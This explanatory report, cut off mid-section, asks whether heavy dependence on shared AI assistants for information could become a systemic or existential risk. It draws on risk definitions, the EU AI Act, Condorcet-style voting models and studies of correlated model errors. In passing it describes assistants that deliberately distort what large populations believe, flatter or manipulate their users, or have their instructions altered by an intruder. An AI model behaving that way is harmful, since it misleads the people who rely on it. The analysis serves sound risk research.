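# Could dependence on AI for information become an existential or societal risk?

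## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An AI assistant is a chatbot or an AI-written search summary that answers a question directly instead of listing sources. Many people now ask a few such assistants the questions they once took to doctors, newspapers, reference books, websites and each other. Researchers disagree about whether this shift could harm whole populations and whether the harm could ever be large and lasting enough to threaten humanity's future.

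Suppose a new respiratory disease reaches a country where most people ask the same AI assistant about their health. They ask whether someone without a fever can spread it. The answer they get is no, which is wrong. Parents send coughing children to school, care homes let in any visitor with a normal temperature, and the local paper prints the same advice because its reporter asked the same assistant. If people had asked fifty different sources, some would still have been wrong, but the disagreement would have been a warning. Here nearly everyone makes the same mistake in the same week, and the error has already reached the places where a careful person would look for a second opinion. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes many apparently separate people or systems fail together. This case differs from ordinary misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims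 in circulation, because the fault is in the source people would use to check such claims.

### Use, reliance and dependence

The damage the wrong answer does depends on what people do with it. A woman who asks the assistant about her cough and then phones a clinic anyway is using it. Her brother relies on it, because he acts on the answer without checking it and keeps visiting their elderly father. Reliance is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything, and most people rely on a pharmacist or a tide table in the same way. Reliance becomes dependence when the brother would not notice if the assistant failed, or could not easily replace it if he did.

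Either condition is enough, and one can hold without the other. Someone who would never spot a wrong answer may have easy access to ten other sources. A rural clinic that has let its medical reference subscription lapse may notice within minutes that the assistant is down and still have nothing else to consult. Substitution means turning to another source when the usual one fails or loses people's trust. It protects the clinic only if an alternative still exists, and it protects the first person only once something makes them doubt the answer.

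A population can also depend on AI for information even if each member could manage without it. Any one household in the example could phone the health ministry, but they could not all get through on the same morning. The number of people who use an assistant is poor evidence for or against dependence, because it doesn't show what they would do if the answers were wrong or stopped coming.

### Four ways a source can do harm

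The disease example involves an honest error, meaning that nobody wanted the answer to be false. Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, which engineers call hallucinations, and an assistant can also repeat what experts believed last month but have since rejected. Most such errors have small effects. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give a wrong birthday as a trivial example. They add that even a grave harm, such as ChatGPT's false statement linking a Norwegian man to child murder, may remain an individual harm if such cases are exceptional. The error in the disease example is more serious because it reaches everyone at once, on a question where everyone has to act.

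The same wrong answer could also be deliberate. The company that owns the assistant might have investments that an epidemic would ruin, a government might have pressured the company to hide an outbreak, or an intruder might have altered the system's instructions. The user would see the same answer as if it were a mistake. But deliberate control is harder to correct, because whoever chose the error for its effect will work to keep it in place after the first complaints come in. AI companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Code, which appears among the *AI Act Documents*, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four specified risks. It defines this as strategically distorting the beliefs and behavior of large populations or of people with high-stakes decisions to make.

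A source can also do harm by becoming unavailable. A bankruptcy, a court order, a cyberattack or a quarrel between governments could take the assistant away in the middle of the outbreak. People would then lack a practised way of finding out what is true just when the remaining sources are busiest, even if nobody believed anything false. Everybody would at least notice a sudden withdrawal.

The slowest harm happens while the assistant works well. Suppose its advice on the disease stays right for twenty years. Health reporters lose their readers, fewer doctors write up unusual cases, and students see little reason to learn what they can look up in a second. But someone still has to examine the first patients with the next new disease and record what they see, because the assistant's answers depend on such records. If this continues far enough, the result is knowledge collapse, a lasting loss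 of shared human knowledge that follows when people stop producing or maintaining it. Gradual loss also makes the other harms worse, because it removes the people who would have caught a false answer or filled in during an outage.

### How severe, how widespread, how lasting

Writers on catastrophe use several terms for very bad outcomes, and the terms demand quite different things.

| Term | Severity | Reach | Permanence |
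|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Extinction, or loss of most of humanity's prospects | All of humanity, future generations included | Permanent |
| Existential risk factor | No minimum of its own, but it must raise the chance of an existential catastrophe | Any | Any |
| Global catastrophe | Very great harm | Much of the world | Humanity can recover |
| Systemic risk under the EU AI Act | A significant impact on the EU market | Able to spread at scale into products that use the model | No requirement |

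The strictest threshold, existential risk, comes from philosophy. In 2013 Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes that definition in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* but prefers, for AI, the narrower focus on humanity in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction (cited in Convergence Analysis, *Are existential risks just about humanity*).

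Both definitions cover more than extinction. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples in which people survive. In one, a catastrophe damages the environment so badly that the survivors must live as foragers forever. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the whole world and no one ever escapes it. The second is a case of lock-in, a state in which people can no longer realistically change their beliefs, values or institutions. It is the more natural example when the worry is a shared source of information.

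Permanence is the hardest condition for an existential risk to meet. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. By that standard, a decade in which most of the world believed dangerous falsehoods would not count as existential if people could recover afterwards.

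Despite these definitions, it is not completely clear what "existential catastrophe" means, as Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Greaves asks, among other things, whether to judge a catastrophe by how the future actually turns out or by the prospects at the time. The choice matters for information dependence because a society that had lost most of its own experts might recover through luck. Only a definition based on prospects could count the years before that recovery as a catastrophe.

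The bar for an existential risk factor is much lower. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose reference entry cites Ord's book, defines it as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord measures a factor by estimating how much the total existential risk over the coming century would fall without it. He told Fitch his guess was that ruling out war between great powers might remove about a tenth of that risk. The same method works in principle for dependence on AI. But calling something a risk factor means little without some estimate of its size, because almost anything that makes societies poorer, angrier or more confused raises the risk by some amount.

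A global catastrophe falls between these. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Global catastrophic risk* entry uses the phrase for any risk of major harm on a global scale, including existential risks. In this report, "global catastrophe" means only one from which humanity could still recover. The entry's example is the Black Death, which by its figure killed about one in ten people worldwide but did not clearly reduce what humanity could go on to achieve.

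"Systemic risk" has an ordinary meaning and a legal one. In the ordinary meaning, which comes largely from the study of bank failures, it is the risk that a failure in one part of a system will spread and stop the whole system from working. The failure does not have to be permanent or cause a particular number of deaths, so a week-long shutdown of a payments network would qualify.

The legal meaning is fussier. Point 65 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* sets three conditions:

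- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which is to say from a model into the products that other firms build with it.

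EU legislators adopted amendments to the Act on 8 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), but did not change this definition. Under the Code of Practice, a risk is given more weight if it moves fast, sets off chain reactions or is hard to reverse, but none of these traits is required.

### Where the disease example falls

The wrong answer about fever is not an existential risk, because it concerns one country and one disease, and doctors would probably see within weeks that people without a fever were infecting others. It is not a global catastrophe either, though it could become part of one if many countries depended on the same assistant and the disease was deadly enough. Covid-19, which killed almost 7 million people by one 2023 count, gives a sense of that scale, but even a pandemic that terrible is far from ending humanity's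 prospects. The wrong answer could be an existential risk factor if the disease were itself capable of ending civilisation and the wrong answer caused the world to miss its chance to contain it.

The example is systemic in the ordinary sense once the same fault keeps schools, care homes, newspapers and officials from doing their jobs properly. Whether it is systemic under EU law is doubtful. It harms public health and can spread through other products, so it seems to meet two of the three conditions. The third is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues read the Act as requiring a risk to be significantly greater in those models than in lesser ones, and hallucination rates tend to fall as models improve. They see only a "narrow road" by which hallucinations might still qualify. A better model may produce more convincing falsehoods, so that more people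 act on them. They think the law is wrong here and that false answers on a large scale should generally count as a systemic risk.

They have a point, because the harm in the disease example comes from how many people ask, and an older model with as many users would do as much damage. The Code lists a tendency to hallucinate among the possible sources of systemic risk, but the four risks it specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Deliberate control of an assistant fits easily under harmful manipulation, but unintentional error, an outage and a slow loss of expertise do not fit well under any of the four.

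### The other meaning of "existential"

Some writers call AI an existential threat without meaning any of these thresholds. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay by a researcher at the Applied Ethics Center of UMass Boston, uses the word "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", to mean a threat to abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human. The author argues that people who let AI decide whom to hire or what to watch will get worse at making those decisions, that recommendation systems leave less room for happy accidents, and that students who no longer write essays lose a way of learning to think. The author expects humans to survive but lead less full lives.

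That is a serious claim about how people ought to live, and it could be true even if no one was measurably harmed. It is easy to confuse with the other claim because both concern the loss of human abilities. From here on, this report uses "existential" only in Bostrom's and Ord's sense, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The loss of judgement that the essay describes still matters under that definition as a form of gradual loss, but its size and permanence remain to be shown.

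### Four views of the danger

Those who see a systemic risk argue that so many people and institutions rely on so few AI systems that a single fault could disable functions a society needs. Those who think the risk could be existential argue that dependence might leave humanity permanently unable to correct its beliefs or govern itself, or unable to meet some other danger. This could perhaps happen through what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until one more causes a collapse. Sceptics reply that AI assistants supply only part of what people know, and that people doubt answers, check them and switch sources often enough to limit the harm. Others are more hopeful and argue that shared AI sources give most people better answers than the sources they replaced, so public knowledge improves on balance.

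These views conflict less than they seem to, because an assistant could be right more often than the newspapers and neighbours it replaced and still mislead a whole country at once on the rare occasions it was wrong.

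## The view that one shared source creates a systemic risk

Simple arithmetic shows the difference a common-mode failure makes. In a hypothetical group of a thousand towns, each has a 1% chance every year that its main source of health advice fails badly, either by giving dangerous advice or by going silent. If every town has its own source and the sources fail independently, about ten towns suffer a failure in a typical year. The standard deviation is about 3, so most years bring between seven and thirteen failures. The chance of thirty or more in one year is below one in a million.

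Now suppose all the towns switch to one assistant, which also has a 1% chance of failing each year. The average is still ten failures a year, the equivalent of a thousand once a century, but the standard deviation is now about 99. In most years no town fails, but each year there is a 1% chance that all thousand fail at once. Over a century, the chance of at least one such year is about 63%.

If damage grew in proportion to the number of towns affected, the two arrangements would do equal harm on average. The case for calling the shared source a systemic risk rests on damage growing faster than that, which seems right for information. When ten towns have bad advice, doctors in the other 990 can help, and somebody will notice the ten towns' strange death rates. When all thousand have the same bad advice, no town is left to help or to serve as a comparison. Long periods without a failure also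 do harm. A source with a 1% yearly chance of failure has about a three-in-four chance of running for thirty years without one, and by then few towns will still be paying for a backup.

The example assumes that the shared source is no better than the separate ones. If a single well-funded assistant failed only once in a thousand years, the average would drop to one town failure a year, and the chance of losing every town at once would drop to 0.1%. Some people would take that trade, but whether they should depends on how bad it would be for all thousand towns to fail at once.

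### How many sources ten assistants are worth

Few countries will have only one assistant. The towns might share ten from different companies, but these give less protection than ten independent sources if they tend to go wrong together. Statisticians express this tendency as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when one assistant's errors don't help predict another's and 1 when all the assistants go wrong on exactly the same questions.

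Suppose N sources are equally noisy and every pair has correlation ρ. If you average their answers, the variance of the average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ) times what it would be with independent sources. So the N sources reduce error only as much as this many independent ones would:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten assistants whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent assistants. A hundred are worth about 1.66, and no number of them can exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which here gives 1.67. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. In a survey, interviewing ten people in one household tells you less about a country than interviewing ten strangers.

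Even weak correlation matters when there are many sources. If the thousand towns kept separate sources whose failures correlated at only 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from 3 to about 32, and the thousand sources would spread risk only about as well as ten independent ones.

### How each person can gain while the group loses

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained why a group can be much more accurate than its individual members. Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone without a fever can spread the new disease. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because 51 or more of them are rarely wrong on the same question. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are each better than a coin toss and vote independently, the majority's chance of being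 right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

If all 101 people instead copy an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But the majority's answer is now the assistant's answer, so the group is wrong one time in ten, where it used to be wrong about one time in fifty. Copying is reasonable for each person, even though it makes the group less accurate.

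Even if only twenty of the 101 people copy the assistant and the other 81 keep judging for themselves, the majority's accuracy falls to about 93%. Whenever the assistant is wrong, its twenty followers all vote for the wrong answer, so 51 of the remaining 81 have to get the question right for the majority to be correct. With thirty copiers, accuracy falls almost as far as it does when all 101 copy.

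The group loses accuracy only because people give up their own judgement. If all 101 kept judging independently and counted the assistant's answer as about five extra votes, the majority would be right about 99% of the time, which is better than without the assistant.

The result reverses in several situations:

- The assistant is more accurate than the independent majority, which here means right more than 98% of the time.
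- The group is small. With fewer than about forty people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right less than 90% of the time, so copying wins.
- People are worse than a coin toss. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and copying the assistant rescues them.
- People were never independent. If their errors correlate at 0.2, the 101 are worth about five, and their majority is right only about two-thirds of the time.

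The last case is probably the most common in real life, because people already share newspapers, schools and rumours. Anyone who uses Condorcet's theorem to argue against relying on AI assistants has to show that the sources people used before were much more independent of one another. Societies also rarely settle facts by vote. The theorem is a rough model of less formal processes, such as a health ministry hearing from many doctors and reconsidering when they disagree.

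The modern version of the worry comes from the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, whose 2021 paper on "algorithmic monoculture" borrowed a farming term for planting one crop everywhere. They considered what happens when many institutions make decisions with the same algorithm. According to Spiro's summary in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the algorithm's errors become perfectly correlated across the institutions, and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears.

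Hiring is the standard example. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated up to twenty firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview from any of the twenty. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are deserved, because some applicants do not fit the job and twenty careful human recruiters would also reject them. But Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants on average, since about as many people get hired and those with offers have more of them to choose from.

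### When the AI learns from the people it advises

The Condorcet example assumes that voters never talk to each other, and it doesn't explain where the assistant's 90% comes from. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that drops both simplifications. In the model, people try to estimate one unknown number, such as the share of infected people who never run a fever. Each person makes a single observation at the beginning, which is noisy but right on average. The best possible estimate is the plain average of all the observations.

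Nobody sees all the observations, so people learn by talking. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. Economists call this DeGroot learning, after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Under mild conditions everyone ends up with the same number, but it usually differs from the plain average because the observations of people with many listeners get too much weight. Acemoglu and colleagues call this difference the learning gap.

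Then they add an AI that both learns from people's beliefs and feeds an answer back to them:

- The AI's new answer = λ × its old answer + (1 − λ) × a weighted average of what people believe now.
- A person's new belief = (1 − β) × the average of what their contacts believe + β × the AI's answer.

The weights in the AI's average stand for its training data, so a group that writes more online may count for more. β is how heavily a person relies on the AI. λ is how slowly the AI changes: near 1 it hardly moves, and near 0 it follows whatever people think at the moment. (The paper writes ρ for λ, but it has nothing to do with the correlation above.)

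Most of the results concern a population split into a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves. Suppose the majority is twice as large, and two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The majority made two-thirds of the observations, so it should have 67% of the influence on the final estimate, but without any AI it has 76%. Now add an AI whose training data represent both groups fairly. The figures below, calculated from the paper's formula with these illustrative numbers, show the majority's share of influence in four cases.

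| How much people rely on the AI | AI updates fast (λ = 0.1) | AI updates slowly (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups moderately (β = 0.5) | 70% | 68% |
| Minority heavily (0.9), majority hardly at all (0.05) | 80% | 72% |

When both groups rely on the AI equally, it brings the majority's share closer to the fair 67%, whether it is fast or slow. But if mainly the minority relies on it, a fast AI is worse than no AI. The minority soon replaces its own observations with an answer based mostly on majority opinion, while members of the majority keep talking among themselves. A slow AI still helps, because its first answer averages what people observed before they began influencing one another, and its later answers move away from that average only gradually.

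The paper's main theorem generalises this. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, there is a range of training weights that improves learning in every case they allow, across a range of segregation levels and however much each group relies on the AI. If it updates faster, no such range exists, so a designer who does not know how people talk to each other or who uses the AI cannot choose weights that are sure to help. Giving the minority more weight does not always help either. When both groups rely lightly on the AI to the same degree, it helps only at middling levels of segregation.

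This is a demanding test, and an AI that fails it might still improve learning in most real populations. The bigger weakness is that no new evidence arrives in the model after the opening round, so slow updating does no harm there. In an epidemic it would do a lot of harm, since an assistant still relying on last month's beliefs could give the wrong answer about fever.

The comparison between one AI and several is more relevant to the risk of a shared source. It involves two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of one. Farmers might know about a crop disease, for example, and city nurses about a hospital infection. In one arrangement, each topic has a local aggregator, such as a trade paper or a specialised AI, which learns only from the informed group and has more influence there than elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that these local aggregators improve learning on both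 topics compared with having none, and that replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global AI uses one set of training weights for everything, so giving the farmers enough weight on crops means giving them too much on hospitals.

The proof applies to a real assistant only if the assistant has to weigh people the same way on every subject. A language model might instead learn to follow farmers on crops and nurses on infections. Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future work the cases where several global AIs compete and where people adjust their trust as they learn.

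A simulation of scientists suggests a similar way to avoid this risk. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) modelled a research strategy as a series of yes-or-no choices, where the value of one choice can depend on several others. Research teams could experiment with their own choices, copy a more successful colleague or ask an AI. An AI that recommended the same best practice to everyone helped only if the problem could be split into separate parts and scientists used the AI in moderation. Otherwise, the community settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. An AI that tailored its advice to each team's situation helped under a much wider range of conditions. Millions of people can therefore share one system without all getting the same advice, though tailoring will not correct an error in the system's information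 about fever.

### How alike current models are

Using assistants from several companies protects a country less if those assistants make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues ran the largest test of whether models do. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

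The comparison with chance slightly overstates the overlap, because some wrong answers are tempting and people choose the same ones too. A more recent test of models on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributed this partly to attractive wrong options. It also shows that shared errors make majority voting less reliable. The majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a person comparing the answers would have had no way to know which one was right.

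Kohli measured how many independent votes a group of models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair of sentences already had labels from 100 people. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent voters would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven, so a user who checks one assistant against eight others and finds that they all agree has weaker evidence than it seems.

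Kohli accounted for the possibility that some items are hard for everyone, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall. Human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kind of task, so people also make correlated mistakes, but less than these models did. However, Kohli treated the majority view of the 100 people as the truth, and a third of the items were the ones on which those people disagreed most, so some of the models' "errors" are reasonable minority opinions.

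Spiro asked three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known and indisputable. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation was still 0.78 after the 154 most suspicious questions were removed.

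The highest figure comes from stock picking. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" more than 95% of the time, both in calm markets and after a fall. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same quality. This is one person's record of one market, and three models whose calls are nearly always "buy" are bound to be right or wrong together.

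| Study | Models compared | Average error correlation | Worth in independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence judgements | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Zhang, stock calls | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

(Spiro gives the second figure as about 1.3. The formula above gives 1.2.)

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. The table omits this figure since the calculation uses the models' right answers as well as their wrong ones, and good models agree largely because they are right.

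Except for Zhang's, the models named here are at least a year out of date. Newer ones might be less alike, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy suggests the opposite. Spiro suggests that the companies train on much the same internet text, use similar human feedback and build on the same basic design.

However, more similar models do not necessarily share more failures. Two independent models that are each wrong on 20% of questions will both be wrong on 4% of them. Two models that are each wrong on 2% of questions, and always on the same ones, will both be wrong on only 2%. As models improve, a second opinion becomes less useful, but people may also need it less often. The systemic worry is about the errors that remain, which a second opinion would not reveal.

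### Similar ideas as well as similar mistakes

For questions with no single right answer, the concern is that everyone gets the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests similar to those of real users. They measured how similar the answers were with a standard tool that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

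In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accept some of this but reject the strong conclusion. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity score. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. But nobody had collected answers from people for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

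In their own test of 15 newer models, about 80% of the metaphors still included a river. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would also have chosen a river. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites a more useful comparison by Wright and colleagues, in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than basic web searches did. Many people would otherwise have used a web search, so this comes closer to showing what a population loses when it switches to AI.

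If officials in fifty countries asked an AI how to contain an outbreak and all received the same three options, no country would try a fourth. That would matter even if the three options were good, whereas sharing a metaphor does no harm.

### Whether the shared errors reach people

Correlated models affect public belief only if people adopt their errors. Spiro looked for this among human forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but both were also moving towards the truth as events unfolded. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

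Spiro acknowledges that this settles little. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than any of the three models' forecasts, so they had little reason to copy the models. The site also reports a median, which a few copiers would hardly move. The timing is an even bigger problem. The "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, but Spiro compared them with predictions from models that did not yet exist, so hardly anyone could have been copying them.

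Spiro also compared the kinds of question on which people and models were too confident. The two patterns already looked much alike before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models had learned their biases from human writing, though with only five categories of question this is at most a hint. If it is right, AI is more likely to confirm old errors than to introduce strange new ones. For example, a forecaster with a common bias who might once have heard a colleague disagree now asks an assistant with the same bias.

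### From shared errors to failing institutions

Widely shared errors can also keep a government from noticing its own mistakes. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop in which people send in complaints and opinions, officials turn them into decisions, and people respond to the results. It lists seven ways AI could break this loop, one of which is making people's beliefs more alike because they rely on models with similar training. Suppose a ministry asks the public about a plan to keep schools open and receives 5,000 thoughtful letters. If most of the writers asked the same assistant about fever, most of the letters will repeat the same opinion, and the ministry will mistake this for wide independent agreement. This could happen even if every letter is honest and the assistant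 works as intended.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research expect AI agents to gather information from other AI agents on people's behalf (*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, 2026). An error could then pass through several systems before any person saw it.

The broadest statement of the systemic view is *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), by thirty researchers including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. The paper defines epistemic risks as risks to humanity's shared ability to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information healthy, and it describes three mechanisms. First, AI can persuade and manipulate people, whether someone intends it or the system just flatters its users. Second, people can hand over so much of their thinking to AI that their own abilities decline, which the paper calls cognitive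 offloading. Third, people and AI systems can learn from each other's output in feedback loops, which narrow the range of ideas available to both.

Yang and colleagues think these mechanisms probably strengthen one another. In the jury example, persuasion increases the number of copiers, and offloading makes the remaining independent judges less accurate. Because of feedback loops, even people who avoid the assistant read things that others wrote with its help. A group's accuracy could fall from 98% to 90%, and then lower, without any single change looking alarming.

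Yang and colleagues warn that this decline could happen but do not predict that it will. They write that AI could also improve how people reason more than any earlier tool, though not by default. They are more confident that feedback loops are already making ideas more uniform. Comparing models is not enough to establish this, because two models can resemble each other without a feedback loop through their users. Yang and colleagues also argue that humanity's ability to handle other dangers, from AI or anything else, may depend on how well its institutions withstand this kind of damage.

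## The view that the risk could be existential

Most countries would recover from a systemic failure that lasted a month, but some researchers think dependence on AI could contribute to a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Most of them share Yang and colleagues' worry about how weakened institutions would handle other dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a general survey of AI risk that lists three broad pathways to catastrophe: misaligned AI, a single point of failure, and overreliance.

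### The argument in five premises

Pieced together from several authors, the argument runs like this:

1. Almost everyone comes to depend on one AI source, or on a few that fail together.
2. The source fails, or somebody captures it and decides what it tells people.
3. The failure damages the means by which people would notice and correct it.
4. Society therefore cannot avert some other disaster, or it settles into a bad state such as a worldwide dictatorship.
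5. The result is permanent, so that humanity dies out or never regains most of its prospects.

The disease example meets the first two premises within one country. It only partly meets the third, because the local paper repeats the mistake but doctors soon notice it. The argument goes further only if doctors stop looking or no one with the power to act believes them. The third premise matters so much because people may lose the ability to see that anything is wrong when a source of information fails, whereas everyone can see when a bridge has collapsed.

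The conclusion is much less certain than any single premise. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 33% chance. At 50% each the result is 3%, and at 20% each it is 0.03%. A fourfold difference on each premise, between 80% and 20%, therefore becomes a difference of about a thousandfold in the result. The multiplication can also make the danger look too small, since it covers only one path to catastrophe. Several authors argue for the fifth premise without relying on all of the first four.

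### Small harms that add up

People discussing existential risk from AI usually imagine one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Toby Ord, for example, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh quotes him and proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up until a trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

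The process has four stages: a small fault appears, it spreads through connected systems, its effects grow as they spread, and at some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. Information can contribute to the third stage through what Kasirzadeh calls an error cascade, in which other systems build on one AI's mistaken output and amplify the mistake.

A thought experiment set in 2040 shows how this might happen. People use AI assistants for decisions and for company. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Fakes are so convincing that people trust neither official documents nor messages from their relatives. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of manipulation have left them too suspicious of one another and of their governments for anyone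 to restore order. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this story, bad information makes it harder to recover from the blackout but does not cause it. That harm comes mainly from a flood of fakes rather than from dependence on an assistant, but dependence could easily hinder recovery too. A blackout across a continent would cut most people off from their assistants, so anyone who depended on one would lose electricity and their main source of advice at the same time.

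Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and rebuilt. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected, whereas a modern crisis can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This greater connection is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but a weak reason to expect it to be permanent. The world recovered from Covid-19, and the connections that spread a crisis also carry vaccines, food and advice, so more connection does not obviously make recovery less likely.

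The second objection is that nobody can track or predict how hundreds of small harms will interact, so the hypothesis is of little use. Kasirzadeh replies that the real world is this complicated, and that regulators who admit this will know to look for warning signs across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks. This is a reason to monitor, but it does not show how close any society is to a threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves estimating such thresholds to later work. Until somebody can estimate one, almost any bad news will seem to fit the hypothesis.

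The risk depends heavily on how quickly societies recover from shocks. A hypothetical country starts with 100 points of resilience and loses 5 to every shock. If it regains at least 5 before the next one, the damage does not accumulate. If it regains only 4, its resilience will run out in fewer than a hundred shocks, even though no shock is worse than those before it. Dependence on AI might push a country from the first case into the second by reducing the number of reporters, doctors and librarians who help it recover. It might also do the opposite, if AI assistants help people recover faster.

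One could also object that the 2040 scenario does contain a decisive event, the cyberattack. The disagreement is then partly about which cause to blame. If only an exceptionally strong attack could have caused the collapse, it makes sense to concentrate on preventing such attacks. But if any of a dozen ordinary accidents would also have caused it, preventing this attack would only have delayed the collapse. The evidence offered better supports a weaker reading, which Kasirzadeh also allows, in which harms accumulate into a catastrophe that falls short of an existential one.

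### Institutions that no longer need people

A different theory makes a stronger case for permanence, and it applies even if the AI never gives a wrong answer. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to pay people and sell them things they want.

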